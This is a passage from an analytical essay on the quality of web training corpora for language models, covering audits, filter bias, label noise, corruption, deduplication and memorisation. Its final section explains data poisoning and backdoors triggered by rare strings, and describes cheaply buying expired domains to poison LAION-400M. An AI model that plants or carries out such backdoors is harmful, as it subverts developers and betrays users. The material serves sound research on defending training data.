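| Garbled extraction | Compare the text with the original page, or have a reader mark leftover menus and broken sentences | Mostly the reader's guidelines |
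| False statement | Check the claim against a reliable source | The use: a misinformation detector needs false examples |
| Honest report of a falsehood | Read the surrounding text | Whether the writer clearly rejects the claim |
| Fiction | Identify the genre | The use: stories help a writing assistant more than a medical one |
| Outdated fact | Find the date of the page and the current fact | The use: old facts suit questions about history |
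| Unlawful content | Match it against a list of known items, or ask a lawyer | The country |

Programs can find many extraction faults and known illegal items without understanding the text. To find false statements, a program has to work out what the writer meant and then check it. A language model can attempt both steps, but someone still has to measure its error rate.

Even the date of a page can be hard to establish. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English pages that Google built from one Common Crawl snapshot. It estimated when pages were written from the day the Internet Archive first indexed each address. The Archive had indexed only about 65 percent of the addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared. A correct date also shows only how old a claim is, and age matters more for some claims, such as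 who leads a country, than for others, such as the temperature at which water boils.

The same sentence can be an error in one dataset and harmless in another. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell et al., 2021) describes an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both were true at the time and would have been harmless in a corpus of separate English and Dutch pages. But the pair came from a collection of supposed translations, where it could teach a translation system to swap one country for another.

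### Audits by human readers

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew roughly 70 languages, to check the quality of multilingual web text. The volunteers reviewed 205 corpora from five public collections, each corpus covering one language or language pair. For most corpora, a volunteer labelled 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, with a further label for bad translations. Fifteen samples contained no correct lines, and in 87 corpora less than half of the text was usable. In the mC4 collection, much of the text labelled Hawaiian was actually Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

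The average error rate depended heavily on how the team weighted the data. In mC4, 72.4 percent of the text was correct if every language had equal weight, but 92.7 percent was correct if every sentence did, because the text in English and a few other large languages was almost all correct. A developer building an English model can reasonably use the higher figure, but it would badly mislead someone building a Hawaiian one.

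There is some evidence that these labels measure something useful. For 21 languages, the team compared its labels with the performance of a translation system trained on similar data. The system tended to do better in languages with a larger share of correct text (a rank correlation of 0.44) and in languages with more text (0.66). The best predictor was the estimated number of correct sentences, which combines the two (0.73).

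*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent audit of a much larger corpus, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. The corpus comes from a European project that Held lists among Marin's main suppliers. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected random documents, 348 per language on average. They marked pornography, leftover menus and broken text, text in the wrong language, and "unnatural" text such as keyword lists and obvious machine translation. Pornography made up less than 2 percent of the documents in most languages. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the other defects in six of the languages.

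| Language | Leftover menus or broken text | Unnatural text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29–43% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| German | 0–3% | 5–13% | 0–1% |
| Portuguese | 30–44% | 4–11% | 0–3% |
| Czech | 4–7% | 24–30% | 0–1% |
| Slovak | 11–19% | 4–9% | 0–2% |
| Bosnian | 52–62% | 3–8% | 66–75% |

It seems unlikely that extraction really failed ten times as often in English as in German. Oepen and colleagues attribute the variation partly to vague guidelines and personal judgement. One Czech annotator called 34 percent of documents unnatural and another called 1 percent, both outside the interval of 24 to 30 percent. The interval accounts for chance in which documents the annotators saw, but not for disagreement about what "unnatural" means. Reading more documents would narrow the interval without resolving the disagreement.

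The importance of the Bosnian result also depends on the intended use. Most of the wrong-language text was Serbian, which Bosnian speakers can easily understand, so the mix-up may matter much less than the figure suggests for a system that answers questions in Bosnian.

### An audit by an AI agent

Manual audits soon go out of date because Common Crawl keeps adding pages. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tried to make an audit repeatable. They gave a language model search and counting tools and asked it to find systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model could read at most 300 documents per run. For each defect, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents by information such as web address or language score. A native speaker then labelled samples of the selected documents, mixed with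 random ones, without knowing which were which.

Three runs, costing less than $3 each, produced seven rules. For six of them, between 53 and 100 percent of the labelled documents were defective, compared with 8 percent of random documents. The seventh rule selected a group of sites that the agent took for machine-translated spam, but only 7 percent of the labelled documents from those sites were defective.

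The largest find was a group of machine-generated pages on free hosting services. It contained 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32 percent of the corpus, all of which had passed the usual filters. Because the pages were long, they supplied 12.3 percent of the words. About 74 percent of the labelled pages were defective, so deleting the whole group would also remove some good text.

Running all seven rules over the full corpus takes 0.7 seconds, because they use information that earlier processing recorded. Having the same language model classify every document from a short extract would cost at least $12,309. At that price per document, classifying Marin's 18.7 billion documents once would cost about $8.7 million, and the developer would still have to check the model's labels.

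The experiment is stronger evidence for the agent's rules than for its ability to search. The same model also found the spam pages when it read 300 random documents, which is unsurprising because a sample of that size would contain about 16 of them. The best of the simpler search methods produced more confirmed rules than any single agent run. Šuppa and colleagues measured only how many of the selected documents were defective, so nobody knows how many defects the rules missed.

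These audits mostly counted faults of form and language, which a reader can judge without checking facts. None measured how often web pages make false claims.

### What should a corpus represent?

A corpus can represent the documents on the web, the people who speak a language, the world's languages, the range of opinion, or the situations in which people will use the model. These targets conflict. For example, the spam group peaked in a crawl from early 2023, where it supplied 38.7 percent of the Slovak documents in FineWeb-2. Those pages belong in a corpus meant to represent web documents but not in one meant to represent Slovak speakers.

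Web text also represents speakers unevenly. Dodge and colleagues used server location as a rough guide to where the writers of 175,000 sampled C4 pages lived. The United States hosted 51.3 percent of the pages. India, which has the second-largest number of English speakers, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many. These figures exaggerate the gap because some Indian and Nigerian sites use American servers, but the team still concluded that C4 is "by no means representative" of the English-speaking world.

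Giving every language an equal share would waste most of the available text. *HPLT 3.0* has about 16 trillion tokens of English and 3.2 billion of Basque, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. If a developer cut every language down to the size of Basque, at most about 640 billion of the 30 trillion tokens would remain. Equal shares also would not guarantee that the text represents the speakers. In up to 25 of the smaller languages, more than half of the documents come from sites about the Bible.

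The attitudes expressed in a corpus vary with its sources. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in articles from Al Jazeera. A developer could change the attitudes in a corpus by changing its mix of newspapers, but there is no neutral mix on the web to aim for.

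Future use is the target closest to the EU's rule, but a pretraining corpus has many uses. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that there is "no truly general-purpose corpus".

### Whose writing filters keep

Filters change what a corpus represents, often without anyone intending it. C4's builders deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect, and found that the word list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the deleted pages were in largely sexual categories. Others dealt with medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

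But the word list wasn't the main reason African American English was scarce. The dialect made up 0.07 percent of the pages in the finished corpus, and restoring the deleted pages would have raised its share only to about 0.11 percent. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a later study that tested 16 automatic filters, also found African American Language better represented in the unfiltered part of C4.

Quality classifiers have subtler biases. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county, and a doubling of local house prices added about 1 point. These effects are modest,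 and school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

The same filter did not appear to score accurate news higher. The team scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Quality scores are also a poor substitute for a safety check. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most harmful sentences remained after quality filtering.

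### Meng's identity

Developers sometimes hope that a large enough corpus will be representative simply because of its size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why size is a poor substitute for random selection. Consider a population of $N$ members, where member $j$ has some value $G_j$. In a poll, $G_j$ might be 1 if a voter supports a certain candidate and 0 otherwise. Let $R_j$ be 1 if the dataset includes that member and 0 if it doesn't. If the dataset includes $n$ members, the difference between its average and the population's average is exactly

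$$\overline{G}_n-\overline{G}_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f=n/N$ is the share of the population in the dataset, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$ across the population, and $\rho$ is the population correlation between $R$ and $G$. This correlation is positive if members with high values of $G$ are more likely to be in the dataset, and close to zero if inclusion is unrelated to $G$.

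The formula follows from writing the dataset's average as the population average of $R_jG_j$ divided by $f$. Subtracting $\overline{G}_N$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. That covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing it by $f$ gives the right-hand side.

Meng applies this to polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, say whether they will vote for Donald Trump. Half of all voters support him, so $\sigma=0.5$, but his supporters are slightly less willing to say so, which gives a correlation of size 0.005. The size of the error is then

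$$0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}}\times 0.5\approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which equals 0.025 when $m$ is 400. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about 400 random ones. In general, the equivalent random sample has about

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

members. A pollster who used the ordinary formula for 2.3 million answers would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, and would be very confident in a badly wrong result.

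A correlation of 0.005 is large for a population of 231 million, where random selection typically gives one of about 0.00007. If the correlation stayed the same, another 2.3 million answers collected the same way would add only as much information as about 400 more random ones.

For most questions about a web corpus, nobody knows $\rho$. It can't be estimated from the dataset alone, because every member of the dataset has $R_j=1$. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result, but there is no equivalent count of what all English speakers think or how they write.

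A developer who keeps the pages that a filter removes can calculate $\rho$ for that filter. C4 had 395 million pages before the word list and 365 million afterwards, so $f$ is about 0.92. The share of African American English fell from about 0.11 to 0.07 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.04. The 365 million remaining pages therefore indicate the original share about as well as 6,500 random pages would. This calculation measures only the effect of the word list, not how far the unfiltered pages already differed from what English speakers write.

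The identity applies to averages, and a language model does much more than estimate an average. A corpus can represent a population badly and still produce a capable model. But a developer who claims that a corpus is representative because it has trillions of tokens is making the pollster's mistake. Meng also stresses that data quality depends on the question, since $\rho$ changes with $G$. The same corpus might be quite representative of the topics people write about but very unrepresentative of their dialects.

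### What random samples miss

A developer who holds the whole corpus can draw documents from it at random, which avoids selection bias when measuring defects inside the corpus. The remaining difficulty is rarity. If a share $p$ of the documents is bad, the chance that a random sample of $k$ documents contains none of them is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

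$$(1-p)^k=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{k}.$$

If people check 4,000 documents, the number in China's manual test, and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad documents could still be 0.075 percent. In a corpus of 18.7 billion documents, that would be about 14 million.

A sample from a corpus of $N$ documents needs about $3N/B$ documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of $B$ bad ones. If $B$ is 250, a number that matters for planted text, the sample needs about 224 million documents. One person reading 240 words a minute would need almost 8,000 working years to read them, and would also have to recognise the bad document, which might look ordinary.

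### How investigators found abuse images in LAION-5B

A targeted search can find rare material if someone already knows what to look for. The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to web images with captions, from Common Crawl. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

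Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He first took a sample of links that an outside party considered suspicious and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, but got no matches. He then used keywords and the dataset's own scores for unsafe content to choose the images most likely to be abusive, and some of these matched. Searching for images with similar content gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates. He also compared the dataset's stored fingerprints, which identify exact copies of an image, with a database of known abuse images. A Canadian child protection centre checked matches, so his team never had to download the images.

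LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matching links, including 1,008 that Thiel had found. That is about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. A random sample of 4,000 links would have had roughly a 0.15 percent chance of including a match, and a sample would have needed about 7.8 million links to have a 95 percent chance.

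LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer worked. But the count covers only material LAION's partners knew about in July 2024. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he guessed that the real total was two to five times what he had found, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000. A list of known images can't establish the total, since it omits anything nobody has reported.

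LAION filtered the dataset for abusive content before releasing it, but now says that filters alone can't guarantee protection. Matching fingerprints of known abusive images works better because people often copy an image exactly. False claims are much harder to match because writers can express the same claim in thousands of ways, and nobody has a comparable list of known false claims.

### What a developer could certify

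A developer could reasonably certify the rate of a common defect in a single source, for a stated use. The sample size needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the size of the source. With 400 random documents, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points. Checking 400 from each of Marin's 152 datasets would mean reading 60,800 documents, or about two years of work for one person. A second reader would double the work, but the Czech audit shows how misleading a single reader's figure can be.

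Large web datasets would need separate figures for each language and crawl, because an average can hide a sudden influx of spam. The certificate should also specify whether the figures are based on documents or words. For the Slovak spam pages, that choice changes the figure from 5.32 to 12.3 percent.

The stated use determines what the readers mark. For a medical adviser, doctors could read a sample of health pages and count those with false or outdated advice. This would take far longer per page than looking for leftover navigation menus, but it would give a rate of factual error, which none of the audits above provides. A claim about representativeness would have to name a population and a characteristic. For example, a developer could compare the shares of Brazilian and European Portuguese in the corpus with their shares among the expected users.

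A developer can't honestly certify that the corpus contains no rare material of a given kind. It can state which lists of known items it checked and how recent the lists were, as LAION did.

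## Do ordinary errors and duplicates average out?

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much harm the errors do. They might do very little if the wrong statements about a subject all differ from one another while the right ones agree, because a model trained on all of them could still learn the right answer. Researchers first tested this idea on image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures.

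### Wrong labels in image datasets

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, the training data included up to 100 with random labels. At that ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because some random labels are right by chance, and each of the nine wrong digits accounted for about 10. The best network still got 91 percent of the test images right. Networks tolerated less noise on harder datasets. On photographs in ten categories, accuracy was still 85 percent with ten random labels for every correct one.

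Their explanation is that each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and mostly cancel, while those from correct labels all point the same way. Noise therefore weakens the useful signal without changing its direction.

Whether errors average out depends more on their pattern than on their number. Suppose 1,000 web pages name the capital of Australia and 600 of them get it wrong. If the 600 wrong pages name 20 other cities equally often, each of those cities has 30 pages, and Canberra leads easily with 400. If all 600 name Sydney, it leads by 600 to 400. Another 1,000 pages with the same split would only widen Sydney's lead, to 1,200 against 800.

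More generally, suppose a question has $K$ possible answers and a share $p$ of the sources is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong answers. The right answer is still the most common one if

$$1-p>\frac{p}{K-1},\quad\text{which means}\quad p<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the noise is below a threshold, which is 90 percent for ten digits. The noise in Rolnick and colleagues' noisiest dataset was just below that threshold. When they made some wrong labels more common than others, performance held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

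The network still needs more correct examples to overcome random errors. It needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits when random labels outnumbered correct ones 10 to 1, and about 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1. A developer can usually collect more pictures of digits, but may not find enough correct examples of an obscure fact, which may appear on only five pages of the web.

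Real labelling errors are also mostly systematic, not random. People are more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimate that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. Larger networks reproduced the systematic errors more than smaller ones did, and they scored lower than the smaller ones on the mislabelled examples once people had corrected the labels.

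This is a problem for anyone who judges a corpus by benchmark scores. If the answer key contains a common mistake, a model trained on a corpus with the same mistake will score higher for it.

### What carries over to next-token prediction

A classifier normally outputs its most likely label, so a lead of 40 percent to 3 percent is enough to make it right every time. A language model's training loss, however, is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in the text, so scattered errors remain in those probabilities. If nothing else on the 1,000 pages indicates which ones are reliable, the ideal model gives Canberra a probability of 0.4. Software that always picks the most probable answer would get the capital right, but software that picks answers at random according to the probabilities would be wrong 60 percent of the time.

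Real models may do slightly better than copy the proportions in their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each problem, he added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one his error generator could produce, then calculated the correct solution's share of that total. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters.

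| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share if the model only copied proportions | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per correct solution | 50% | 56.3% |
| Two random errors | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors | 20% | 36.1% |
| One error that always follows the same false rule | 50% | 48.8% |

A stricter version of the first measurement gives 59.0 percent. The models favoured correct solutions over random errors but generally did not when the errors followed a consistent rule. In that case they favoured whichever version was more common. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. Krestnikov also replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every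 "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models didn't favour the true version there either.

These experiments are small and mostly use artificial text, and one consistent rule lost some ground to the correct solutions for reasons Krestnikov couldn't explain. His measure is still an improvement on earlier work, which usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. By that method, the 86-million-parameter models appear to favor the correct answer in 87 percent of cases, largely because random errors divide the remaining probability among many wrong answers.

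Consistent errors are also hard to detect. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) discusses datasets that programs extract from scientific papers, where a misread unit or wrong number can spread through a chain of citations until it outnumbers the correct values. No purely statistical check can then separate it from the truth, so someone has to know the physics or trace the numbers to their source. Web writers copy each other at least as freely as scientists do, so many false claims on the web probably behave like the consistent rule in Krestnikov's experiments.

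### How damage grows with the corrupted share

Encoding errors and broken extraction fill pages with meaningless text rather than false statements. A developer may want to know how much of this text a corpus can contain before the model's performance drops.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how damage grows with the share of corrupted tokens, $\varepsilon$. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data were corrupted and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The damage is the relative increase:

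$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{corrupted}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1.$$

A standard argument predicts that damage grows with the square of $\varepsilon$. Training on clean data moves the parameters toward $\theta_0$, a low point of the loss. A little corruption moves the low point to $\theta_\varepsilon$, and if everything varies smoothly,

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta(\varepsilon)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(H^{-1}g)^{\top}G\,(H^{-1}g).$$

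Here $g$ is the extra gradient from the corrupted text, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, and $G$ is the curvature of the loss on clean test data. The parameters shift in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The slope of the test loss is zero at its minimum, so doubling the shift from that point quadruples the increase in loss.

The measurements didn't follow this rule. They fitted a power law,

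$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number. Both $a$ and $C$ changed during training, and at the end of the planned training budget both were higher for larger models.

The exponent matters most when the corrupted share is small. Suppose 10 percent corruption raises perplexity by 5 percent. Then 1 percent corruption raises it by 0.05 percent if $a=2$, 0.16 percent if $a=1.5$, and 0.5 percent if $a=1$. A developer who assumed $a=2$ when the true exponent was 1 would underestimate the effect of 1 percent corruption by a factor of ten.

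Halder and colleagues propose that the valley is almost flat in many directions. Training makes slow progress along those directions and usually stops before it finishes, and corrupted text can push the parameters a long way along them. In their model, the clean signal still to be learned shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$, while the influence of the corruption grows as $T^{\gamma}$. When the two are in balance, the exponent is

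$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma},$$

which lies between 1 and 2 if $\beta$ is larger than $\gamma$. They expect the exponent for larger models to start near 1 and rise towards this value, and the exponent for smaller models to start near 1 and fall.

They proved the result for a simplified model, and applying it to language models requires assumptions they haven't established. Over a limited range, the sum of a linear term and a squared term can also look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. The finding that no single exponent fits every model and training stage is better supported than the explanation for it.

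Halder and colleagues corrupted C4 by inserting short chats that were unlike ordinary bad web pages. In each chat, the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was random gibberish in one set of experiments and French text in another. Because the unusual character always came before the reply, a model could learn to expect gibberish only after that character. Garbled text that appears in the middle of normal pages without such a cue might do more damage.

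Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, corrupted ordinary pages instead. They replaced half of the tokens in some C4 documents with random ones and trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens, with between 0 and 50 percent of the documents corrupted. They then added a term for data quality to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

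$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}+E.$$

$Q$ is the share of documents left intact, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated to Halder and colleagues' exponents. The fit gave $\beta\approx0.396$ and $\gamma\approx0.401$.

Subramanyam and colleagues describe the models as robust to moderate corruption because $\gamma$ is well below 1. But the loss also falls slowly as clean data are added, so $\gamma$ alone is a poor guide to what corruption costs. According to the formula, a corrupted corpus is worth as much as a clean one of size

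$$D\times Q^{\gamma/\beta}\approx D\times Q^{1.01}.$$

When a quarter of the documents were corrupted, the corpus was about as useful as a clean one three quarters its size. The corrupted documents contributed almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact, but they did little harm beyond wasting that part of the training.

The waste matters less when there is more text. With 10 percent of the documents corrupted, the fitted formula gives an increase in loss of about 0.042 for 100 million tokens and 0.007 for 10 billion. The same rate of garbled pages is therefore a bigger problem for a language with little text on the web than for English.

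The formula implies that when corruption is small, damage grows roughly in proportion to it, whatever the model's size or stage of training. Halder and colleagues' results suggest that this is too simple. Neither team tested fluent falsehoods. A page that names Sydney as Australia's capital still helps a model learn to predict English, so even thousands of such pages might barely change perplexity.

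### Repeated text and memorisation

Duplicates don't average out, because every copy pushes the model in the same direction. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding ideas 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's builders had already removed some duplicates. About 3 percent of the documents in C4, and nearly 14 percent of those in a corpus of news articles, were near-duplicates of others.

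"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. One version dropped near-duplicate documents, and the other cut any run of at least 50 tokens that had appeared elsewhere. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.9 percent of the tokens a model generated were in runs of at least 50 copied exactly from the training text. With deduplicated data, the figure was between 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

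Copying was far more common when the researchers supplied the beginning of a duplicated passage. Given the first 32 tokens, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40 percent of the time. Copying an advertisement is only a nuisance, but the passage could also contain someone's phone number.

Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it sometimes made them better at predicting Wikipedia text. It also made the test scores more trustworthy. About 4.6 percent of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, so a model could do well on them by memorizing the training data. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 24 on the rest.

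Lee and colleagues point out that deduplication might delete the credit for a passage but keep the passage, because text crediting a source often appears in many places. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models memorise less after deduplication, but suggests that any method fast enough for a huge corpus will miss some copies, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

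*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an early open model, argued that developers should deduplicate the data for any model they deploy, even if its scores don't improve, because this reduces leaks of training text. Most later experiments looked only at scores, so they didn't measure this benefit.

### How many repeats are harmless?

Repetition can also make a model worse at everything else. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1 percent of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10 percent of the training tokens, and used the rest only once. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way performed only as well as one with 400 million parameters. If the repeats had merely wasted a tenth of the training, performance would have dropped much less. The model probably did this badly because it used much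 of its capacity to memorise the repeated text.

Muennighoff and colleagues reported more reassuring results in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). When they repeated the whole dataset evenly, up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and further passes helped less and less. In one small experiment, with 146 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the loss kept improving until the 59th pass, whether or not they had deduplicated the data first.

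The two findings are consistent because they concern different patterns of repetition. Four passes over a large corpus present each document four times, which isn't enough for a model to memorise most of them. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, the model was trained on the same few documents 100 times. A corpus-wide duplication rate doesn't capture this difference. Two corpora could each be 10 percent repeated text, one because many pages appear twice and the other because a few appear thousands of times.

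The safe number of repeats also depends on the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to runs with a single pass, then used it to predict the loss of longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher, and the gap grew faster than the number of repeats, especially for large models with little unique data. The models still learned from repeated tokens, but overfitting also added more to the loss. A limit that works for a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

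### Why deduplicate across every crawl?

When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all of FineWeb's crawls at once, benchmark scores barely rose, which seems to contradict the argument above. They deduplicated each crawl separately instead, but the K2 and Marin teams have since deduplicated their entire collections.

One explanation is that the global method kept worse text than it removed. In the oldest crawl, deduplication against the newer ones removed more than 90 percent of the text. A model trained on the removed text, after that text was deduplicated on its own, did better than one trained on the text that remained. Useful pages tend to stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so a rule that keeps only the newest copy removes them from the older crawls. Much of what remains in those crawls is advertising and other text that soon disappeared from the web.

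The K2 team avoided this problem by deduplicating the corpus and then repeating the documents that had been widely copied. This preserved the useful information in the number of copies and let the team control how often the model trained on each document.

The FineWeb experiments were also too short to show the full effect of duplicates, because the longest runs covered only about 2 percent of the final corpus. A page with one copy in each of the 96 crawls would appear about twice in such a run, which is harmless. In a single pass over the whole corpus it would appear 96 times, close to the number of repeats that caused so much damage in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment. A developer who trains on most of a large corpus has much more reason to remove duplicates than these tests suggest.

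Global deduplication removed only about 8 percent of Marin's text, so there was little risk of throwing away the best part of an old crawl. Deduplication also made the later mixing step more reliable. If a page is in five of the datasets, the developer can't control how often the model trains on it just by choosing a weight for each dataset. Li and colleagues likewise deduplicated the sources of their 22-trillion-token corpus before they searched for the best mixture.

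### Which defects deserve a numerical limit?

A numerical limit is most useful when a program can count the defect and the count predicts the harm. Repetition comes closest to meeting both conditions. The limit should apply to the number of times the model trains on any one passage, which is the number of copies left in the corpus multiplied by the number of passes over them. For example, if five copies remain and training makes three passes over them, the model trains on the passage 15 times.

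Four exposures would be a cautious default for ordinary text, given Muennighoff and colleagues' result. Developers could allow more for documents they have chosen to repeat, provided they test the effect on a model close to the final size. In one study, ten passes over the filtered DCLM corpus worked well. Allowing repeats doesn't make sense for private information, which a model can leak even if deduplication has left only one copy.

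The case for a fixed limit is weaker for garbled text. In Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments, garbled text mostly wasted training, and a developer with plenty of text may sensibly decide that better cleaning isn't worthwhile. Halder and colleagues' exponents also shift, so one threshold is unlikely to suit every model. Publishing the rate of garbled text for each source and language would be more useful, because people who build models for smaller languages could see how much usable text they have.

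A limit on the share of false statements in the whole corpus would be close to useless. Suppose 500 pages give the same wrong dose for a drug and 300 give the right one. In Marin's starting corpus, those 500 pages would be fewer than 3 in every 100 million documents, so the corpus would pass almost any limit, but a model trained on it would probably repeat the wrong dose. A corpus with millions of scattered mistakes about well-known subjects could fail the limit and still produce a model that usually gets those subjects right.

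A better test would check each question separately and require the right answer to be clearly more common than the most common wrong one. A developer couldn't do this for every fact on the web, but could do it for a list of questions where a mistake is dangerous, such as drug doses, with experts supplying the answers. The developer would need to run the test on the final training mixture, because deduplication and sampling weights can change which answer appears most often.

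## Does planted text average out?

Counting right and wrong answers works for questions that somebody has thought to ask, such as the correct dose of a drug, but an attacker can pick a question that no legitimate page answers. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text where a developer will train on it, to change the model. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters.

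A simple calculation shows why a backdoor might not average out. Suppose $b$ planted documents contain the trigger followed by the attacker's chosen behaviour, and $m$ ordinary documents contain the same trigger followed by something else. A model that reproduces the proportions in its training text gives the planted behaviour a probability of

$$\frac{b}{b+m}.$$

This formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. Many pages name Canberra as the capital of Australia, so $m$ is large for planted pages that name Sydney. If a planted behaviour depends on a trigger that nobody else uses, $m$ is zero, however much clean text the developer adds. But the formula assumes that the model learns the pattern at all, and a handful of documents among billions might be too few for that.

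### What it costs to plant text

For years, research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this assumption on ten image datasets. These datasets contain links instead of images, so each user who downloads the images gets whatever the current owner of the web address supplies. Some of the addresses had expired, and anyone could buy them. For 60 US dollars, an attacker could have bought enough addresses to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent, of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B.

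The team bought some of the expired addresses but served no images from them. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. It also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack changed how the model labelled a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

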